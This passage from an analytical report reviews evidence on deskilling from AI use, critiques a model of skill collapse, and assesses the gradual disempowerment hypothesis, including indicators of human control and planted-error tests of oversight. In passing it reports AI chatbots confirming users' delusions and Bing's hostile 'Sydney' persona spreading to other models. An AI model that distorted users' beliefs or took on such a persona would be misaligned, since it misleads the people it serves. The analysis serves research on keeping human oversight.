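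### The colonoscopy studies

Much of the debate concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system switched itself on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared unaided examinations in the three months before AI arrived with unaided examinations in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 per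 cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or 21 per cent of the original rate.

All the centres used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre España that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors might find less. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The patients may therefore have differed too, although the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

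The rate with AI switched on, 25.3 per cent, is another reason for doubt. It was also below the old unaided rate of 28.4 per cent, though not by a statistically significant margin. Randomised trials have found that AI adds about 8 points on average, so one would expect the assisted rate to be higher than the old unaided rate if the patients and the workload had stayed the same. The numbers also fit the explanation that Budzyń and colleagues suggest, which is that those trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at unaided work.

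The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and for the fourteen men from 25.2 to 22.4, a change small enough to be due to chance. Centres with high rates beforehand fell the most, as tends to happen after an unusually good spell. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Replying to letters about the paper, the Budzyń team said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill.

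The longest study, by contrast, found no significant decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes how Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. Doctors whose detection rate had been 25 per cent or higher continued to improve in unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, though that study included none. Over three years doctors may also improve for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss.

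A letter about the Okumura study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that examinations without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Such distraction would be a harm of using AI rather than a loss of skill, but it would make the adenoma detection rate a doubtful measure of either. Invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so the two groups of patients may also have differed despite the matching.

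*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It is the only one of these studies that took AI away again. It counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure does not need a laboratory result, but it is less well tested.

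| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after removal than before. This is limited evidence of safety. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent or a rise to about 31, so the study cannot rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors did only 476 of the planned 688 examinations after removal. They were also gaining experience throughout the study, and without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether they would have learned more had they never used AI.

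The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and were tested on the others, whereas the Norwegians no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary and disappear after the AI is removed. A doctor who is used to prompts might search less carefully on a day without them, then readjust. Such a decline would harm patients at the start of an outage but not a month later, and a short period of practice might correct it.

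### Students and programmers

For skills that people are still learning, researchers have run randomised experiments, which give much better evidence of cause. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand maths students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised it and then sat an exam without help. One group practised with their books and notes. Another could also use GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, through an ordinary chat window. A third used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving the answer.

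During practice, the chat group scored 48 per cent higher than the group with books, and the hint group 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the chat group scored 17 per cent lower than the book group, while the hint group scored about the same as the book group. So the harm depended on how the tool worked, and large gains in practice did not lead to gains in the exam. The students sat each exam straight after practising, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would have lasted until the end of the year.

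Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 mostly junior programmers who knew the language Python but not Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They all completed coding tasks with Trio, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz without it. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill that people need most when checking a machine's code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who asked the AI for explanations did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, but they chose to do so and may already have been keener to learn. The experiment shows how people learn a new tool in one sitting of about an hour, and the effect of years of such work is still unknown.

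Neither experiment shows anyone losing a skill. Both show that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it.

### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with automation for decades, so they provide the best available evidence on long exposure. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. But nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost.

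In *Flying the needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator and found that recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, tended to do worse than short-haul pilots. This fits Bainbridge's argument that skills fade with disuse, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

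The table sets the main studies against the requirements above.

| Study | Unaided test before AI or automation | Comparison group without it | Length of exposure | Test after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | No | 3 months | No |
| Okumura and colleagues | Yes | No | Up to 3 years | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes | No | Months | Yes |
| Bastani and colleagues | Not needed, random groups | Yes | 4 sessions | No later test |
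| Shen and Tamkin | Not needed, random groups | Yes | 1 session | No later test |
| Casner and colleagues | No | No | Years | No |

None of them meets every requirement. The studies with a proper comparison group lasted hours, and the longer ones had none.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats skill as part of a wider risk to human autonomy. It concludes from early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It also reports that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. The evidence on skill is indeed early. Automation bias is a form of over-reliance rather than a loss of skill, though *Measuring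 and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that over-reliance can lead to deskilling.

### A model of skill and delegation

Since no study has followed people for decades, a long-term assessment has to extrapolate. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose a mathematical model for doing so. It tracks two quantities between 0 and 1: human skill, *H*, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, *D*. The first equation gives the speed at which skill changes:

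dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign is learning. People learn only from the work they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster if they already have some skill (H + ε), and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, which increases with both skill and delegation. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

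With the paper's baseline values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, a person with a skill level of 0.8 who delegates a tenth of her work gains about 0.0073 per time step and loses 0.0024 through forgetting, so her skill rises. If she delegates half, she gains 0.0041 and loses 0.0120, so her skill falls. Her skill stays constant if she delegates about a quarter of her work.

The second equation describes how delegation changes:

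dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

Here *K* is the ability of the AI on the same scale as *H*. The first term means that people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse. The second is peer pressure, which grows as more people delegate. The constants γ and δ set the strength of the two effects.

When *K* is below 1, these equations have two stable states, one in which people have full skill and delegate nothing, and another in which they have no skill and delegate everything. A society that starts close enough to either state will drift towards it.

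Park and colleagues simulated a society of 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation. When the AI's ability was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.594 when the AI's ability was 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90, and 0.045 at 0.95. The researchers place the threshold near 0.85, where skill falls most steeply. They call the result the enrichment paradox, after a finding in ecology that a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

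They then required the simulated people to do a share of their work without AI, with the AI's ability at 0.90:

| Work done without AI | Final skill |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The simulated people in Park and colleagues' model start with a skill level of about 0.8. They end at 0.159 with no required practice, and at 0.305 with 20 per cent practice, or one day a week. Park and colleagues correctly emphasise that the second figure is 92 per cent higher, but it is still a loss of over 60 per cent and well below 0.5, which the paper treats as the threshold for resilience. If the model is right, one day a week isn't nearly enough, and people would need about two.

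### Testing the model

The decay rates are the easiest part to check against evidence. Park and colleagues calculate them with the formula

β = −ln(1 − decline) ÷ time

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the Polish endoscopists, a 21 per cent fall in 12 weeks gives −ln(0.79) ÷ 12, or about 0.02 a week. If that rate continued for 52 weeks, the doctors would lose 64 per cent of their skill, and their detection rate would fall from 28.4 to about 10 per cent. After three years they would have lost about 95 per cent. No study has observed anything like this, and Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years.

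Part of the problem is that the formula leaves out learning. Park and colleagues justify this by saying that the doctors used AI continuously for three months, but the doctors used it in only 734 of the 1,382 examinations after it was introduced and practised unaided in the rest. Skill may fall for a while and then level off, as the full equation allows, but a single fall over three months cannot show where the decline would stop.

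The rates for the other groups have worse problems. The model treats the 17 per cent gap between Bastani's students as forgetting, at a rate of 0.047 per session. But those students were learning new material, and each exam covered what they had just practised, so the gap reflects a failure to learn, which is a different process with a different remedy. For satellite navigation, Park and colleagues convert a correlation of −0.68 between its use and spatial memory into a 30 per cent decline, although a correlation doesn't give the size of a decline.

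They treat a report that 38 per cent of pilots failed basic tasks as a 38 per cent loss of skill, on the grounds that nearly all the pilots would once have passed. But the two numbers can be far apart. If pilots' scores were spread evenly between 70 and 90, with a pass mark of 70, and everyone lost 5 points, a quarter would fail, but average skill would fall by only about 6 per cent. Their source for the failure rate is also odd, since it is a paper on what pilots think about during automated flight. And they cite *Flying the needles* as evidence that pilots keep their motor skills, though according to its subtitle, automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills".

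Park and colleagues' largest test uses PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds' school performance. The average maths score across OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Their model uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation and, with three parameters, closely fits 102 scores from 15 countries. But they acknowledge that curricula and populations also changed over those two decades and that a pandemic closed classrooms, and they say the data are consistent with the model but do not establish a cause. Each round also tests different pupils, so falling scores are not evidence that any pupil forgot what they had learned. A gradual fall of 5.6 per cent is also little help in judging whether skill collapses at a threshold.

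The threshold of 0.85 appears only in the simulation. In the equations, full skill remains stable at any AI ability below 1. Park and colleagues explain that random variation pushes people past the tipping point early. The starting point probably matters too. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and have an incentive to delegate once the AI is better than they are, so a threshold a little above 0.8 is unsurprising. When Park and colleagues varied five other settings, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92, but they did not vary the starting skill in that test. One of the five, the range of tasks that AI can do, does not appear in either equation.

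The claim that dependence is practically irreversible is also doubtful. According to Park and colleagues, people with no skill would need about 2,000 steps to get back to 0.5 even if all AI disappeared, and a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. But solving their first equation with D = 0 and the same constants gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as skill returns, and their own sensitivity analysis gives at most 78. Recovery would take roughly as long as the loss, since 92 steps of full delegation would reduce a skill of 0.8 to about 0.05. People in the model do get stuck, but mainly because they have no reason to stop delegating while the AI is better than they are.

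Park and colleagues also estimate the ability of real AI systems by dividing their scores on four tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. By these estimates, AI passed the threshold years ago. But a step in the simulation has no fixed length, so the model does not predict when skill should collapse, and nobody can say whether a collapse is overdue.

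To their credit, Park and colleagues say that the threshold follows from the structure of their equations, that nobody has observed it, and that it remains a hypothesis until long-term studies test it. They also think current evidence supports their decay rates, but this reading of the evidence seems too generous. The model is still useful for showing which measurements are missing. Researchers could test it by following people whose AI tools differ in ability, to see whether skill drops sharply at some point, and by measuring how long those people take to recover their skills once the tools are gone.

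### The reply that freed time builds other skills

People who stop doing one task can get better at another. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation in a letter about the Polish study that has the same title. An endoscopist who can rely on AI to spot growths might spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They argue that this shift is not harmful in itself but becomes unsafe if institutions fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

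The comparison with calculators is the strongest reply to the worry about deskilling, because it accepts that some skills will fade. Few people regret becoming slower at mental arithmetic. But as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, calculators are highly reliable and replace one narrow skill. Language models are less reliable, and they can take over reasoning, writing and judgement, which people also need to check the models.

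Park and colleagues answer the reply by adding a second skill to their model. If people delegate the first skill and do nothing with the time they save, the first collapses and the second stays the same. If they put all the saved time into the second, their average skill rises slightly. But if AI is good at both, both collapse, however people divide their time. Park and colleagues conclude that shifting time to another skill delays the loss but doesn't prevent it.

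That conclusion depends on people having no third skill to turn to. Whether they will always find something else worth learning depends on how AI develops and what work people want from one another, neither of which can be determined from the model. There is little evidence from workplaces. The Polish study found no change in the number of advanced adenomas, as one might expect if doctors had shifted their attention to more important growths. But it did not measure where doctors directed their attention, and advanced adenomas were too rare for it to detect a modest change.

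Reallocation addresses only part of the worry, even if it works. Suppose the ten radiologists in the invented health service read fewer scans and become much better at advising surgeons. Their patients may be better off on ordinary days. But if each radiologist also slows from 50 scans a day to 25, together they can read only 250 a day in an outage instead of 500, which is too few for the 300 urgent scans that arrive. The service would depend on the software for urgent scans, even though it still employed the same ten people and each of them was, on the whole, a better doctor.

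## Assessing a gradual loss of human influence

A health service that cannot read its urgent scans without software has little bargaining power when the supplier raises the price. Its patients may also be unable to get a person to look at their scans. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that such losses could add up until people have little influence over their society. Nobody has observed this outcome, so an assessor has to identify which parts of the argument rest on evidence and decide what to measure.

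### The argument and its premises

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and governments broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect it is more because institutions need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If machines could replace them all, institutions would have less reason to treat people well.

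| Premise | What people have observed | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Firms and states rely on people's work, taxes and cooperation | How much of the good treatment comes from that need |
| Machines will reduce the need | AI does some paid work and writes some of what people read | That it will replace people in almost every role |
| Institutions that need people less will serve them less | Some oil-rich states answer little to their citizens | That AI would do the same to established democracies |
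| A loss in one area weakens correction in the others | Companies have used their money to sway laws and public opinion | That such effects would outweigh the corrections |
| The loss becomes permanent | Nothing comparable | All of it |

The economy's need for people is easy to measure. Payments for work have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70 per cent. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left the rest to people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for the remaining work too. Firms that insisted on human decisions would then lose business to faster rivals, and fewer people would train for jobs they expected machines to take, which would speed up the change.

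People might lose economic influence without becoming poor. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer from shares or state payments but have less and less say in economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many struggle to afford necessities.

The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology has always needed people to spread it, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most ideas, that limit would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues offer a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their articles became training data for later models, and some models from other companies could then adopt the same personality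 after a few lines of prompting. The example shows that one model's traits can pass to others, although people did most of the spreading.

The argument about the state is partly historical. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, which limits what a ruler can do. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have neither that incentive nor that limit.

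Kulveit and colleagues then consider whether healthy institutions could correct unhealthy ones. They argue that institutions can also use their influence on one another to do harm, as when tobacco companies used their profits to sway lawmakers and public attitudes. A correction may also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and supported everyone who had lost their job, people would have an income, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

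The best real-world evidence for the third premise comes from rentier states, which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. They fit relative disempowerment better, since many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in the source of government income. One online reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, which seems fair, and mentioned rentier states as one of the few it offers.

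### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects from a sociological perspective that gradual scenarios assume technical progress will continue undisturbed by society's reaction to it. One related model explicitly assumes no external disruptions apart from limited resources, and he thinks Kulveit and colleagues implicitly make much the same assumption. In their scenario, each change reinforces the next without meeting resistance.

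Jedlička describes several things that could change the course of AI development. People act on their beliefs about a technology even when those beliefs are wrong, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. They also organise to resist it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Political systems also differ, so the European Union, China and the United States are unlikely to follow the same path. He uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which the mere expectation of very powerful AI causes an upheaval large enough to redirect AI's development.

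This criticism is largely right about the scenario's emphasis, but Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that competition would displace those who held back, and that governments with AI surveillance could prevent protests. Both answers are conjectures, and the paper discusses them only briefly.

Jedlička's examples also fit the opposing case. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because the studios could not make programmes without writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to fade. Resistance may therefore work best early, while employers and governments still need the people who resist. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and he does not claim that his mechanisms are a method for building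 scenarios.

An assessor can still use the criticism by including people's reactions in a scenario. In one future for the fictional scan service, managers keep cutting the number of human readers and nobody objects. In another, a missed tumour becomes a national scandal in year 6, parliament gives every patient the right to a human reading, and the managers have to hire again. An assessor who wrote only the first scenario would have assumed the answer to the question under study.

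### Law, ownership and votes

Another objection is that people don't need to be useful to stay in charge. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. Pensions give this argument some support. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions, because they vote in large numbers. But those states still rely on the work of other citizens, and no one has seen how a government treats its voters when it needs nothing from any of them except their votes.

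Two papers doubt that votes would be enough to preserve human influence. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), people could keep their voting rights and formal authority while real decisions moved elsewhere. Each time officials let a machine decide, they would lose some of the expertise and standing they need to challenge it later. The paper presents this as a prediction, not a measured effect. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) bases its doubt on the great inequalities of wealth and influence that already exist in countries with free elections and a free press. These show that fair elections do not guarantee equal power, but the influence in those countries is still held by people.

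Ownership is the other legal safeguard, since people who own the machines can live on the profits and give the orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. That decline was slow, though, as the House of Lords could veto most laws until 1911, and the power passed to other people.

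Owners can lose influence while getting richer. Suppose a family's savings grow by 5 per cent a year while the economy grows by 15 per cent because of AI (invented figures). After twenty years the family has about 2.7 times as much money, but its share of the economy has shrunk to about a sixth of what it was. Whether this matters depends on what the family wants. Its money will buy more bread than before, provided bread has not become much more expensive, but far less influence over what companies build or whom politicians listen to.

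The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions over to AI is bad. People are often selfish or incompetent, and an AI that shared their aims might run things better and even give them more effective control over their situation. The essay also asks why people couldn't deal with problems as they emerge. They often could, unless the arrangement had become too entrenched to change by then.

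As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, a lot therefore depends on whether people can take back the decisions they have handed to machines. A patient who lets software read her scan has given up very little if she can still ask for a doctor to read it instead.

### Disempowerment in conversations with an AI

Most of this debate concerns the future, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in the present. They used AI models to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

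They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. One can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For instance, they rated this potential as severe if the AI confirmed a user's delusions, or if a user left decisions in many areas of life to the AI. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user sending a message the AI had written and then saying, "it wasn't me".

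| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate or severe potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (under 1 per cent). Sharma and colleagues point out that small rates can still mean many people. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000 conversations.

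These rates are rough. An AI model graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, and over 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's. But an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly graded just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. However, Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never go back and tell it.

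Rates for one week can't establish a trend, however accurate they are, so the researchers also used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. But the users who give ratings may have changed. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 20 troubling ones and 500 complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100, the troubling share rises from 2 to 3.3 per cent, though the number of troubling conversations is still 20. Sharma and colleagues say they can't attribute the increase to any single cause.

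Someone may also have accurate beliefs and act on her own values, yet have no influence over society's institutions, such as the tax system. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues could occur with or without much situational disempowerment. As one possible link, they suggest that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, so that more and more important work would reflect values nobody really holds. They don't test this link, follow users from one conversation to the next, or compare Claude's advice with what the same people would have heard from other sources, such as a friend or a horoscope.

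Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than conversations in general. If companies trained their models to win such ratings, they might unintentionally make the problem worse. However, when the researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, it neither encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour much. Users were less pleased than average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values.

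### Turning the hypothesis into indicators

An assessor testing the claim that people are losing influence needs measurements that could support or contradict it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several, including AI's share of national output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These are worth collecting, but they mostly track how much machines do. A company could let AI make nine-tenths of its decisions and still have directors who can quickly overturn any of them.

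*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. That requires people to sense what is happening, decide what to do and act. It also matters who is in control and of what, since a health minister may have plenty of control over a service while its patients have none. The definition suggests asking who can contest a machine's decision, who can reverse it, and how long a reversal takes. For the wider argument, an assessor also needs to know whether the state still relies on people's work and taxes.

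To measure contestability, the assessor could find out how many people affected by a decision can get a human to review it, how much time and money this takes, and how often they succeed. The number of complaints alone is misleading, because people complain little both when they are content and when they have given up. A formal right to challenge a decision can also be of little use, as it was for the subpostmasters who had to challenge Horizon in court without most of the evidence.

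To assess reversibility, the assessor should name the person who could overturn the decision and find out what would happen if they did. The managers of the scan service are allowed to switch off the software at any time, but if they did so today, 1,500 scans a day would go unread, so in practice they could switch it off only briefly. An assessor who read only the contract would miss this problem, which a rehearsal would reveal. A rehearsal would not show, however, whether a manager would dare to act when a minister or a large supplier objected.

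Estimating how long a reversal would take can reveal a loss of human influence that formal records don't show. The scan service would need thirty more radiologists to go back to human reading. If every radiologist the region trains joins the service, this would take five years at six trainees a year, but fifteen if training posts close and the number falls to two. The managers' legal powers are the same in both cases. Such estimates are easy to get wrong, because other hospitals may want the same recruits and the time needed can jump when the last teacher retires. A short reversal time is also of little use if nobody realises that a reversal is needed.

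The state's reliance on people is the hardest to measure. An assessor could track the share of public revenue that comes from taxes on wages and spending, the share of national income that goes to workers, and the number of people the army and police need. Tax figures can overstate the state's reliance on people. Suppose a government pays every citizen £20,000 a year from taxes on AI companies, and each citizen pays back £3,000 of it in sales tax. The accounts would show £3,000 of revenue from each citizen, though the government would lose nothing if it stopped both payments. Workers' share of income could also stay at 60 per cent while a small, highly paid group came to earn most of that share. A fall in either share might reflect an ageing population or a tax reform rather than AI.

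Chin and colleagues list lagging and distorted information among the ways people lose control, and these indicators can be both late and misleading. Tax statistics might change only after employers have stopped needing most of their workers. An agency that knows its appeal rate is being watched can improve it by making appeals easy to file and routinely rejecting them.

A single reading of these indicators would settle little, so the assessor should repeat them every few years and state in advance what would count against the hypothesis. If machines took over much more of a country's work in ten years while appeals kept succeeding and reversals became no slower, that would be evidence against the third premise. The premise would gain support if decisions became harder to contest mainly where the state had come to rely least on people. Estimating the probability of a permanent loss would still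 require assumptions that can't be drawn from these figures.

### Testing with planted errors

An indicator of human influence can change for good or bad reasons. Suppose doctors can overrule the software's reports on the scans they order, and the share they overrule falls from 8 per cent in the first year to 3 per cent a few years later. The software may have improved, leaving less to correct. Or the doctors may have become more deferential and stopped looking for mistakes, in which case they would have given up much of their influence while keeping the formal right to overrule any report.

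The service can tell these apart by planting errors. Staff take 50 old scans with known answers, put one mistake in each report, and mix the reports in with the ordinary ones. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the doctors catch 45 of the 50 both at first and later, they are as watchful as before, and the software has probably improved. If they catch only 20 the second time, they have become more deferential.

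The results also give an estimate of how often the software is wrong. If doctors overrule only reports that contain an error, the software's error rate equals the share of reports they overrule divided by the share of errors they catch.

| | First year | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reports overruled | 8% | 3% |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Estimated share of reports with an error | 8.9% | 7.5% |
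| Errors nobody catches, out of 2,000 reports a day | 18 | 90 |

The software has improved only slightly, and five times as many errors now get past the doctors. A manager who saw only the fall from 8 to 3 per cent might have thought the supplier had done well. With 50 planted errors, chance could slightly change the number caught, but it is very unlikely to explain a fall from 45 to 20. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two catch rates are about 79 to 96 per cent and 28 to 54 per cent.

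For the test to be fair, the planted errors should resemble the software's real ones and be equally hard to spot in both rounds. If doctors know when the test is under way, they will look harder than usual. Staff also have to make sure that nobody treats a patient based on a false report.

A low score could also mean that the doctors have lost the skill to find errors, rather than the habit of looking for them. To check, staff can show them similar scans without the software's report. If the doctors find tumours without the report but miss them when it says the scan is clear, they are deferring to the software. If they miss tumours in both cases, they need practice, and telling them to be more sceptical won't help.

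Some deference does little harm. If the software made an error in only one report in 1,000, doctors who caught 40 per cent of its errors would miss about one error a day. The time they saved might help their patients more than extra checking would.

The method works only where somebody knows the right answer. An assessor can plant a wrong measurement in a scan report and be sure it is wrong. If software recommended prison sentences, planting anything but a gross error would be much harder, because experienced judges often disagree about the right sentence.

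## Estimating probabilities over decades

Planted errors can show how watchful doctors are this year, but planning for the next thirty years also requires estimating how likely the software is to fail when nobody can do its work. The scan service has no record of such an event, so the assessor has to estimate its probability from smaller events that people know more about.

### Event trees

An event tree begins with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, which may work or fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to use event trees and fault trees on a large scale to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

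Suppose the scan service loses supplier A for a month in 2 per cent of years (all figures for the service are invented). When that happens, supplier B, the backup, fails too 10 per cent of the time. If both are gone, the ten radiologists cannot keep up with the urgent scans 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because several are ill. Multiplying along each branch gives the chance of each outcome in a year:

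| Outcome | With today's skill | After a loss of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A keeps running | 98% | 98% |
| A fails, B takes over | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| A and B fail, staff cope | 0.18% | 0.02% |
| A and B fail, staff cannot cope | 0.02% | 0.18% |

The right-hand column describes the same service once its radiologists have become too slow to read all the urgent scans by hand. They would then fail to cope in, say, 90 per cent of such emergencies. The yearly risk to urgent patients rises ninefold, from 0.02 to 0.18 per cent. Tests of the software alone would not reveal this increase, because the software is as reliable as before.

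To draw the tree, an analyst needs a list of safeguards in the order they act and the probability that each will fail, given what has already gone wrong. For supplier B, that probability is its failure rate in months when supplier A is already down, which is higher than its average rate if the two share a cloud company.

Event trees work badly when no particular event starts the trouble, as when a profession gradually loses its skill. In the table, this loss appears only as a change in the last probability, which the analyst has to get from another source.

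### Fault trees

With a fault tree, the analyst starts from the harm and works backwards through its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. If the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, adding the probabilities gives a good approximation when they are small.

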